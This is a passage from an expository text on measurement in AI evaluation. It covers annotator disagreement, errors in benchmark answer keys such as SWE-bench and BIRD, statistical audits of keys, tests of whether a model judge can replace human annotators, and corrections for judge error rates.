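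Annotators can instead record every answer they consider reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call a *response set*. For each answer, the evaluator compares the share of annotators who include it with the share of the judge's runs that include it. The judge's score is the mean squared difference between these shares, so a lower score is better.

In the second case above, a judge that always chooses "not rude" when forced could still have the same response sets as the people. Another judge could match the people's forced choices but mark only one answer as reasonable each time. Forced-choice agreement would favour the second judge, even though the first would block the same replies as the people. Real models differ in this way. On a task about the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that a model would mark the positive label as reasonable after choosing the negative one ranged from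 0.10 to 0.53, depending on the model.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They used each of several agreement scores to pick the best judge, then measured how well that judge decided which outputs to block and how accurately it estimated the share of outputs with a given property. Judges chosen by standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first at detecting toxic comments and Mistral Small ranked seventh under forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first under response sets.

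These results rely on simulated human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues collected response sets from the models, but for people they varied the assumed rate of finding a second answer reasonable, within the range they had estimated for models. The study therefore shows that using forced choices can lead to selecting the wrong judge, but not how often this happens with real annotators.

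An evaluator who already has forced-choice labels doesn't need to replace them all. In the simulations, 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings were enough to estimate the information missing from the rest, and judges chosen using these estimates did almost as well as those chosen with complete response sets. If the evaluator can't collect even that many response sets, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's distribution of labels with the human one instead of counting how often the judge matches the majority.

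### A label that could not serve as an oracle

Sometimes annotators disagree so much that their labels can't be used to test a judge. In the astronomy pilot described in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, for example, the non-expert and the professional team barely agreed. Both read abstracts of later papers and decided whether a research question had since been answered, partly addressed, posed again but left open, or ignored. Five models labelled the same 90 items.

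| Who is compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The non-expert and the professional team | 0.17 |
| The professional team and each of the five models | 0.17–0.26 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo | 0.71 |

The models agreed with the professionals at least as well as the other person did, but a kappa of 0.26 is still very low. Agreement was no better on the 31 items the professionals were surest about, where their kappa with GPT-4.1, the pilot's usual judge, was 0.11.

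Comparing one model with another would not have revealed the problem. The two newest models gave the same label to 67 of the 90 items, but their agreement had little to do with how either person read the categories. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo agreed even more, perhaps because both rarely chose "answered". They used it for only two and four items, compared with 25 for GPT-4.1. When neutral codes replaced the category names but the definitions stayed the same, GPT-4.1's new labels had a kappa of only 0.57 with its original ones, so it had evidently relied partly on the meanings of the names.

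The labels carried some signal. GPT-4.1 labeled 74% of the questions as taken up by later research, but only 20% when it was given abstracts retrieved for a different question. Three GPT models never ranked any two of the main question-writing systems in opposite orders, although they sometimes rated two systems as tied. The paper concludes that comparisons made with one fixed judge are defensible, but that a statement such as "39% of the questions were answered" means little unless it names the judge. The comparisons still need some caution, because three models can share a bias that people don't have.

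The pilot had only two human raters and 90 items, so the true level of human agreement is uncertain. But the case suggests that if careful people working independently can't apply a label consistently, and slips aren't the cause, the label can't be used to check whether a judge is right.

### Rewriting, keeping or dropping disputed labels

When annotators disagree about a case that the evaluator can settle, the best remedy is to rewrite the guidelines. If some people pass a reply that leaves out the £4 postage deduction and others fail it, the shop can decide that the deduction is essential and have them relabel the affected answers. It can even do this for politeness, since a shop is entitled to decide how its chatbot talks. Imposing one standard on the psychiatrists would be harder to justify, because they disagreed about what helps a patient.

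Keeping the distribution of labels makes more sense when the disagreement is informative. If six of ten annotators call an answer polite, the evaluator records 60% and checks how close the judge's estimate is to that figure. A judge that always answers "polite" then does not get full marks for matching the majority. Estimating the distribution takes more annotators. The distribution also includes careless mistakes as well as real opinions, so the evaluator should first remove labels that annotators reject when they recheck their own work.

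Dropping an item is reasonable if nobody could answer it from the information provided, but dropping every item that annotators disagree on can discard most of the data. Keeping only the commit messages with unanimous "what" ratings would have left 34 of 400, and He and colleagues found that restricting the analysis in this way made the confidence intervals 1.3 to 2.0 times as wide. The test would also have been easier and given no evidence about how the judge handles difficult messages. An evaluator who drops items should report how many and why.

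Pooling annotators' labels into one is most justified when a question has one right answer and annotators make independent mistakes. If each of three annotators is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Pooling also produces the yes-or-no verdict that most tests need. It is least justified when annotators hold different standards. If two people rate a response 1 and two rate it 5, the average is 3, which none of them chose, and a judge scored against that average is rewarded for choosing the middle.

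The shop can therefore pool its labels on whether an answer follows the returns policy, as long as it has checked that the annotators understood the policy. For politeness, it should keep the individual ratings and turn them into a verdict only when it has to act, using a rule it chose beforehand. For example, it might rewrite any reply that at least three in ten people find rude. If it later decides that two in ten is too many, it can change the rule without collecting the ratings again.

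## Finding errors in reference answers

Suppose the shop has a test of 1,000 questions, and 50 of the stored answers are wrong in a way that a chatbot never matches. A chatbot that answers 80% of the other 950 correctly gets 760 matches, so it scores 76.0%. Of its 240 failures, 50 are label errors, which means that the fault is in the answer key and not in the chatbot. If a share *e* of the keys are wrong and the chatbot is right on a share *s* of the sound questions, then:

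score = *s*(1 − *e*)

share of failures that are label errors = *e* / (1 − *s*(1 − *e*))

| Accuracy on sound questions | Score | Failures | Share of failures that are label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.0% | 240 | 21% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 145 | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 69 | 72% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 50 | 100% |

The same 50 wrong reference answers matter more as chatbots improve, because they account for a larger share of the apparent failures. A developer who reads the 98% chatbot's failures to find its weaknesses will mostly find errors in the reference answers.

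In this example, the wrong keys lower every score by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if some chatbots match the wrong keys, either because they make the same mistake as the annotator or because the key was in their training data. A chatbot that correctly answers 96% of the questions with correct keys and matches all 50 wrong keys scores 96.2%, higher than the 95.0% scored by a chatbot that answers every question correctly.

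### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the developers fixed it. Hidden tests then check that the model's change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. These tests serve as the reference answer, although the developers wrote them to check their own fix rather than to grade other solutions.

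Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair or unclear, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers judging each one independently. In August 2024, OpenAI released 500 of the reviewed tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure in announcements of new models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which the model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the audited tasks so flawed that even a very capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

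The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that rejects correct solutions because of an unimportant detail. In one task, the model must make a diagram tool show the type information in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the developers chose but the task description never mentions. A correct solution that gives the function a different name fails before the tests can run.

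Another 18.8% had overly wide tests, which check for things the description doesn't ask for. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers' change fixed three problems with one function. The tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. The shop would make the same mistake if its answer key required the £4 for postage when a customer had asked only about the deadline for returns.

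OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it audited, or 59.4%. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to be flawed. It didn't audit the other 362 tasks, so 16% is a minimum for the share of all 500 that are flawed.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A flawed test can therefore reward a model for having seen the solution in training.

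OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks built in a similar way. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents that could run the code, supervised by a researcher, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other review, five engineers checked each task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. The tasks that the filter did not flag received no detailed review, so some of those may be broken too.

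These faults can raise scores as well as lower them. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 that aren't known to be broken, so it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. Even if the model passed all 69, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other main faults, perhaps by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering it from training.

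The three engineers who first reviewed each task probably missed so much in part because they had to imagine how a correct solution might fail the tests, whereas the later auditors could look at actual attempts that the tests had rejected.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks after either audit, so other researchers can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate old scores. Ganhotra argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail would list the reviewers' findings, the unstated requirements in the tests and the developers' steps to limit leaks, and would give a second score on any cleaner subset.

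### Errors in other kinds of answer key

Audits have also found high error rates in reference answers that are simpler than test suites. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts judge each question, its answer and its written solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts considered all the evidence. They approved 668 questions unchanged. Two teams independently proposed corrections for other questions that looked repairable, and a final reviewer chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed in the collection, marked as uncertain.

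One of the wrong reference answers concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the second model should accept the draft if both models are the same. In theory, it should accept 100% of the time, but the reference answer was less than 100%, on the grounds that different computing routines on the chip produce slightly different numbers.

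Some of the 1,143 revisions don't affect scores because they changed only the written solution, which graders don't use. Where the question or answer changed, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the revision. Across all text questions, they gained about 8 to 11 points. The ratio of these gains suggests that roughly a quarter of the text questions had a fault that could affect a score.

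The corrections hardly changed the ranking of the seven models with listed results. None overtook another, although two that had been tied separated slightly. However, all seven scored higher on the revised questions than on the full set. GPT-5.2, for example, got 52.5% of the revised questions right but 43.3% of the full set. The gap may be because the full set still includes the uncertain questions. It could also be because models helped suggest the repairs, which would make the new keys more likely to match models' answers.

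Corrections had a much larger effect on rankings in a study of text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of 121 examples in Spider 2.0-Snow. One question in BIRD asks about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. The study counts ambiguous questions as errors, so some of these examples have several defensible answers rather than a clearly wrong one.

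Jin and Zhu then drew 100 random examples from the larger BIRD development set, corrected the 48 that contained errors and retested 16 agents. The accuracy of the agent CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader fell to seventh and the runner-up to eleventh. The correlation between the rankings before and after correction was only 0.32.

Chance is unlikely to be the main reason the rankings changed, even though the sample of 100 is small. Before the corrections, the agents' ranking on the sample had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on the full set. The rankings changed because agents differed in how often they matched the incorrect keys. In several examples, the annotator had forgotten to exclude duplicates from a count. CHESS excluded them and was marked wrong. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, made the annotator's mistake in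 two of these examples and was marked correct.

Label errors can also make a strong model appear average. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language that lets a computer test whether a conclusion follows. A model passes an item if its formula is logically equivalent to the stored one. Two reviewers with training in logic found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 FOLIO items (42.5%) and 42 of 100 MALLS items. The FOLIO figure is high partly because some items are stories of about six sentences, where one mistake makes the whole item wrong. GPT-4 had generated the MALLS items, but the dataset's makers had described this part of the dataset as checked by people.

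On the original FOLIO key, Gemma 4 scored 50.9%, GPT-4o-mini 48.4% and Qwen3 47.5%. On the corrected key, they scored 74.2%, 61.5% and 58.5%, and Gemma's lead over the next model grew from 2.5 to 12.7 points. If the wrong formulas had been impossible to match, Gemma would still have led by about 7 points on the original key, so the weaker models may have matched more of the wrong formulas than Gemma did. The models also received corrected definitions of the symbols they had to use, so the change in scores may not come only from the corrected key.

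### Reviewing the items that models fail

Checking every item by hand is expensive, so most auditors start with those that strong models get wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned parts of 15 older benchmarks this way in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They had several models answer each question, then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the stored answer if that was the only problem, and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One removed question, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", was written by a crowd worker who changed "is" to "isn't" in an ordinary question to test whether models would admit that a passage didn't contain the answer.

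They call the cleaned versions *platinum* benchmarks and intend them to be good enough for a reliable model to score 100%. The table shows how many errors the models made on average before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Errors before | Errors after | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | Answering questions about a passage | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
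| SVAMP | Simple arithmetic problems | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd WSC | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Researchers had largely stopped using some of these benchmarks because they assumed that the remaining failures were label errors. This was mostly true for SVAMP but mostly false for Winograd WSC. In one Winograd question, stirring coffee with a pen is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models tested, the leading ones in January 2025, answered that "it" meant the pen rather than the coffee.

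Cleaning also revealed that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division even when it was already a whole number. For example, it calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then answered 738. Vendrow and colleagues generated more problems like this and found that the model made the mistake 20% of the time when the correct answer was a prime number. Such a pattern is hard to notice when errors in the benchmark cause about half of the apparent failures.

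A reviewer can also save time by having a model explain what might be wrong with each item. Jin and Zhu built an agent that runs test queries on the database and writes a report on each example. It flagged 274 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, and people confirmed 228 of them (83%). The agent cost $0.44 per example.

Brunello and colleagues had Gemma label each logic formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and suggest a replacement for any it didn't label correct. People would review the uncertain formulas first, then those labelled incorrect, then those labelled correct. In a simulation with a reviewer who never makes mistakes, checking about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS was enough to make 90% of the formulas correct. Without guidance, the reviewer would have had to check 76%.

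Those savings depend on trusting Gemma's replacements. Only 58% of the MALLS formulas were correct at the start, so fixing 5% by hand could raise the figure to at most 63%. The rest of the improvement comes from replacements that nobody has checked. This could be acceptable for training data, but it's risky for a test used to evaluate Gemma or a similar model.

### A statistical test for wrong keys

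A strong model can fail an item because the key is wrong or because the item is hard. Comparing the results of many models can help show which is the case. Stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones when the item is hard but the key is correct, and may match it less often when the key is wrong. Suppose the shop's key says that a member has 30 days to return shoes, but the correct answer is 45. Weak chatbots that overlook the membership rule will match the key, and strong ones that answer correctly won't.

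Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turn this idea into a score. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the properties of exam questions together. In the four-parameter version, the probability that a model matches the key is:

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The model's ability is *θ*, and the other four values describe the item:

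- *a* is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones.
- *b* is its difficulty.
- *c* is the floor, the chance that a very weak model matches the key, for example by guessing.
- *d* is the ceiling, the chance that an extremely strong model matches it.

For a four-option question with *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25, if the ceiling is 1, a weak model (*θ* = −1) matches the key 34% of the time and a strong one (*θ* = 1) matches it 91% of the time. If the ceiling is 0, the figures are 22% and 3%, so greater ability makes a match less likely.

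The method has three steps:

1. Estimate each model's ability, using only items on which better models generally do better. This prevents wrong keys from distorting the abilities.
2. Keep the abilities fixed and fit *a*, *b* and *c* for each item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0.
3. Compare how well the two curves explain the results.

The comparison uses the average log-likelihood, ℓ, which is higher when a curve gives a higher probability to what the models actually did:

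Δℓ = ℓ(*d* = 0) − ℓ(*d* = 1)

A positive value means the falling curve fits better, so the key is suspect. Suppose two weak models match a key and two strong ones don't. The best rising curve can do little better than giving every model a 50% chance of matching, which makes the average log-likelihood ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. A falling curve might give the weak models a 90% chance and the strong ones 10%, which makes the average ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11. The difference is about 0.59, so the item goes near the top of the list for review.

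Letting the ceiling vary and looking for items with a low one is simpler but works less well. Of the 19,164 items that Land and Bikel fitted, 12,357 had a ceiling above 0.999, which leaves no way to rank them by ceiling. The fitting procedure can also settle on a poor solution. It gave one item with a wrong key a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, but the forced comparison flagged that item.

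Land and Bikel applied the method to the answers of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks test factual knowledge or mathematics, and others test whether a judge picks the best of several responses. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those that were a matter of taste, 95% had a wrong reference answer. In one of these, the response marked as best claimed that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan.

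Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models contradicted the key achieved much of this accuracy without the statistics, scoring 91.5% on the same measure. The full method also needs many models. With 29 models, its accuracy in the top 100 fell from 98% to 90%, and with seven it was 71%, slightly worse than counting disagreements. Counting is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who has results from only a few models.

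The flagged items can also expose a model that has learned the key. Land and Bikel included six reward models, which score responses and are often used in training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the suspect keys on the preference tests, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen these benchmarks in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. The results can't show which explanation is right, but a high score from this model is less trustworthy.

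### When models check the key

The 95% figure relies on a model's judgement. Reading 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 decide which keys were wrong, given models' arguments for and against each one. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing it from the group barely changed the ranking of suspect items. If strong models make the same mistake, however, they will contradict a correct key together, and GPT-5.4 will probably judge the key wrong.

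RM-Bench tests whether judges prefer substance to style. In its hardest chat items, the right choice is a short, accurate response and the wrong one is a detailed response with factual errors added. The method flagged 32% of these items, a far higher share than in most other categories. Land and Bikel explain that the short response may contain so little information that the detailed one is better despite its errors. But the same pattern would appear if strong models were biased toward detail, which is the bias RM-Bench was designed to find, so a person has to check the facts to tell which explanation is correct.

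Difficult questions can cause false alarms too. The method flagged six of the 165 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that two independent experts had to answer correctly. On the flagged questions, weaker models seem to answer at random while stronger ones settle on a plausible wrong option. This produces the same pattern as a wrong key. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not as proof that the key is wrong.

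The opposite problem is an error that goes unnoticed because every model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss such items, so their error counts are minimums. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items from the main analysis because all the models that write answers had given the same answer. Most of these answers matched the key, but the models and the key could both be wrong.

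Many errors also fall below the cut-off. In Land and Bikel's study, 81% of the 874 flagged items, or about 710, were wrong or a matter of taste. Only 3% of the unflagged items were, but there were more than 18,000 of those, so they contained roughly 550 more. The top of the list is a good place to start a review, but reviewing only the flagged items would miss those 550.

Comparing two separate audits can give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. A team from the company Arcwise had earlier found 161 errors in BIRD Mini-Dev by hand. Jin and Zhu's agent found 138 of these, or 86%. If its 228 confirmed finds are also 86% of all the errors, the total is about 266. The two audits together found 251, which leaves about 15 undiscovered, and a further search by hand found 12 more. This estimate assumes that the audits missed errors independently. If both tended to miss the same subtle errors,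 the true total is higher.

### Why reviewing only failures inflates scores

An error in a reference answer can cause a correct output to be marked wrong or an incorrect output to be marked right. An evaluator who reviews only the outputs marked wrong will find only the first kind of error, so each correction can only raise the score.

Suppose a chatbot passes 800 of the shop's 1,000 questions and fails 200, and 5% of the verdicts in each group are wrong. Then 40 of the passes and 10 of the failures are wrong, so the true score is 77.0%. If the shop reviews only the failures, it finds the 10 errors there and raises the score from 80.0% to 81.0%, moving it further from the true score.

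Jin and Zhu's results show how large this effect can be. They corrected a random sample instead of a set of failures, so their corrections could change verdicts in either direction. On average, 16.4 of an agent's 100 verdicts changed from fail to pass and 8.0 from pass to fail, for a net gain of 8.4 percentage points. Counting only the corrected failures would have given a gain of 16.4 points, almost twice as much. Four of the 16 agents scored lower after the corrections, which a review of failures alone could not have shown.

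The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 did not reliably solve. It could therefore show that tests rejected correct solutions, but it gave little information about how often the tests accepted bad ones.

To avoid this bias, the shop can review all the failures and a random sample of the passes. If *N* is the number of questions, *P* the number of passes, *f* the share of sampled passes that turn out to be wrong, and *R* the number of failures that should have been passes, then:

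corrected score = (*P*(1 − *f*) + *R*) / *N*

If the shop checks 200 of the 800 passes and finds 10 that should have failed, *f* is 0.05 and the corrected score is (760 + 10)/1,000 = 77.0%. The margin of error from sampling is about 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, which the shop could reduce by checking more passes.

When comparing two chatbots, the shop should apply the same review procedure to both. If it reviews only the questions that chatbot A failed, it will find A's correct answers that were marked wrong. It will miss questions that A passed by matching a wrong reference answer and chatbot B failed by answering correctly. The comparison would then favour A even if every correction was right.

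Reviewers should not know the results in advance, just as when they check synthetic items. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers judged each task from the description, tests and developers' solution before they saw the automated analysis. The shop's employees should work out each answer from the returns policy before they see the key or the chatbot's reply, and they should get passes and failures mixed together and unmarked.

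## Extending human labels with a model judge

Suppose the shop's chatbot sends 5,000 replies a week. The staff can label a few hundred of them, and a model judge can grade them all. The shop may want to know whether the judge is good enough to replace an annotator. It may also want to estimate what share of all the replies its staff would have passed. The staff's labels make that estimate possible even if the judge often makes mistakes.

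### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the comparison with a held-out human to decide whether a model judge can replace human annotators. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. For example, three employees and the judge could each label the same 100 replies as polite or rude.

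1. **Leave one person out.** The shop sets A's labels aside and uses those of B and C as the standard.
2. **Compare the judge with that person.** For each reply, the shop works out how many of B and C agree with the judge and how many agree with A. Suppose the judge is closer to them on 14 replies, A is closer on 16, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as A on 84% of replies, and A does at least as well as the judge on 86%.
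3. **Allow for cost.** A judge is cheaper than a person, so the test subtracts an allowance from A's figure. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. With 0.15, the judge beats A if its 84% is significantly higher than 71%. A paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01.
4. **Correct for multiple tests.** The shop repeats the comparison for B and C. Three tests give the judge three chances of a lucky win, so the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure makes the cut-off stricter. To beat two of three people, the judge needs two p-values of about 0.018 or lower instead of the usual 0.05.
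5. **Count the wins.** The share of annotators the judge beats is its winning rate. It passes if the rate is at least 0.5, which means two wins out of three.

Saying that the judge "beat" A is generous, because A was the closer match slightly more often. The allowance strongly affects the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, all four failed on every dataset but one with an allowance below 0.05, and nearly all passed on nearly every dataset with an allowance above 0.3. The shop should therefore choose the allowance, and write down why, before it sees any results.

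Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight datasets. With four labelled examples added to the prompt, at least one model also passed on a ninth, SummEval, which contains ratings of summaries. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two conversations.

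Success also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for colour features but did poorly on shape features, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. A judge that passes for politeness may fail for accuracy, so the shop needs to test each property separately.

### A test without shared annotators

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every item. Crowd workers often label a few items and leave, and many public datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, which 11 of the paper's 20 datasets did not meet.

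AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels per item, which can come from any annotators. It samples items at random with replacement and picks three human labels for each to form the first panel. It then forms a second panel by replacing one of the three labels with the judge's, and calculates agreement within each panel, normally with Krippendorff's alpha. The test repeats this process several hundred times.

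The judge passes if the mixed panel, which includes it, keeps agreement within a set margin in at least 95% of the repeats. By default, disagreement may rise by up to 10% of the human panel's level. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56. If the human panel's alpha is 0.90, the mixed panel's must stay above 0.89. The margin is tighter where people agree more, because a judge's differences from them are harder to justify.

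In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated annotators, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the better judges. It accepted more good judges than the original test did at the same rate of false passes.

Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on real data, giving 201 judge-dataset pairs. When the prompt asked the models to reason first, they passed in 71 cases, or 35%. When each judge used the prompting method that suited it best, they passed in 95, or 47%. Some of the extra passes may be luck, since a judge with several attempts has more chances to pass by accident.

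Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on four of the 20 datasets, including one about persuasion and one about loneliness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed most often, failed on those four with every prompt. A judge's success on another task is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the shop's replies.

### What passing does not show

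Both tests measure how closely a judge matches a group of people, who may share a mistake. For labels with fixed categories, Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. A judge that applies the returns policy correctly may therefore fail if the employees misremember it. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the judge shares with people.

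Some evidence links passing to accuracy when people are mostly right. One of Omar and colleagues' datasets consists of small photographs with known labels, which a person identified correctly 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is reassuring for tasks on which annotators rarely make mistakes, but it can't show what happens when they often do.

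A judge can also pass the test without noticing failures. On SummEval, the annotators gave 89% of summaries the top mark for consistency with the source. Mistral 7B, a small model, gave the top mark about as often and was the most successful judge for consistency, although its overall scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's scores. Stronger models gave the top mark only about 30% of the time. If the shop wants a judge to find the few bad replies, it should use the version of the test that gives rare labels more weight and check how many bad replies the judge catches.

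The test is also easier to pass when the annotators are careless, so Calderon and colleagues recommend publishing the agreement between annotators and using a smaller allowance when it is low. Omar and colleagues found that a judge giving random labels could pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they advise using the test only if agreement is at least 0.2.

A model judge that passes the test against a whole group of annotators can also fail against a subgroup. On the DICES safety ratings, four models passed overall, but three of them failed when Omar and colleagues ran the test on Latinx annotators' ratings alone.

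If the shop has a manager who knows the returns policy thoroughly, it can use a variant of the test that treats the manager's labels as the standard. The test then compares how closely the judge and an ordinary employee match those labels, so the result no longer depends on what most employees believe.

### Correcting for known error rates

A judge that could replace an annotator may still be too lenient or too strict on average. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that gives the right verdict on 85% of outputs can produce an average score 15 points too high or too low, depending on which mistakes it makes. In the worst case, it could rank two chatbots in the wrong order even if their true scores are almost 30 points apart.

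If the shop knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the average. *Sensitivity*, *q*₁, is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and *specificity*, *q*₀, is the share of bad replies that it fails. If *θ* is the true share of good replies, the judge's pass rate *p* is:

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

The first term is the good replies it passes and the second is the bad ones it lets through. Solving for *θ* gives:

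*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 70% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected share of good replies is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.50/0.75, or 66.7%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 667 are good, and the judge passes 633 of them. It also passes 67 of the 333 bad ones, for a total of 700, or 70%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. They point out that the same judge can overstate one chatbot's accuracy and understate another's. The judge in this example overstates the accuracy of chatbots that are right less than 80% of the time and understates the accuracy of those that are right more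 often. It also makes differences look smaller, so two chatbots that are 10 points apart appear 7.5 points apart.

The denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and the correction becomes unstable as J approaches 0. In the example, J is 0.75. If the true specificity is 0.75 instead of 0.80, the corrected figure falls from 66.7% to 64.3%. If a poor judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60 passes half of all replies, the corrected figure is 50%, but it falls to 33% if the specificity is really 0.55.

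People have to label some replies to estimate these error rates, and averaging those labels might give a more precise answer than the correction does. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise. Their condition implies that a judge equally accurate on good and bad replies must be right at least 85% of the time, even if it can grade an unlimited number of replies. The 85% figure applies in the best case, when half the replies are good. If 90% are good, the judge must be right about 93% of the time.

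None of the seven judges tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest, so newer judges may do better. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues take a different approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Instead of estimating two error rates, the evaluator measures how far the judge's average is from people's on a random labelled sample, and adjusts the judge's overall average by that amount:

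estimate = judge's mean on all the unlabelled outputs + mean of (human − judge) on the labelled ones

Suppose the judge passes 70% of the shop's 5,000 replies. The shop picks another 200 replies at random, and both the staff and the judge label them. The staff pass 128 and the judge passes 138, so the average difference is (128 − 138)/200 = −0.05. The estimated staff pass rate for the 5,000 replies is 70% − 5% = 65%.

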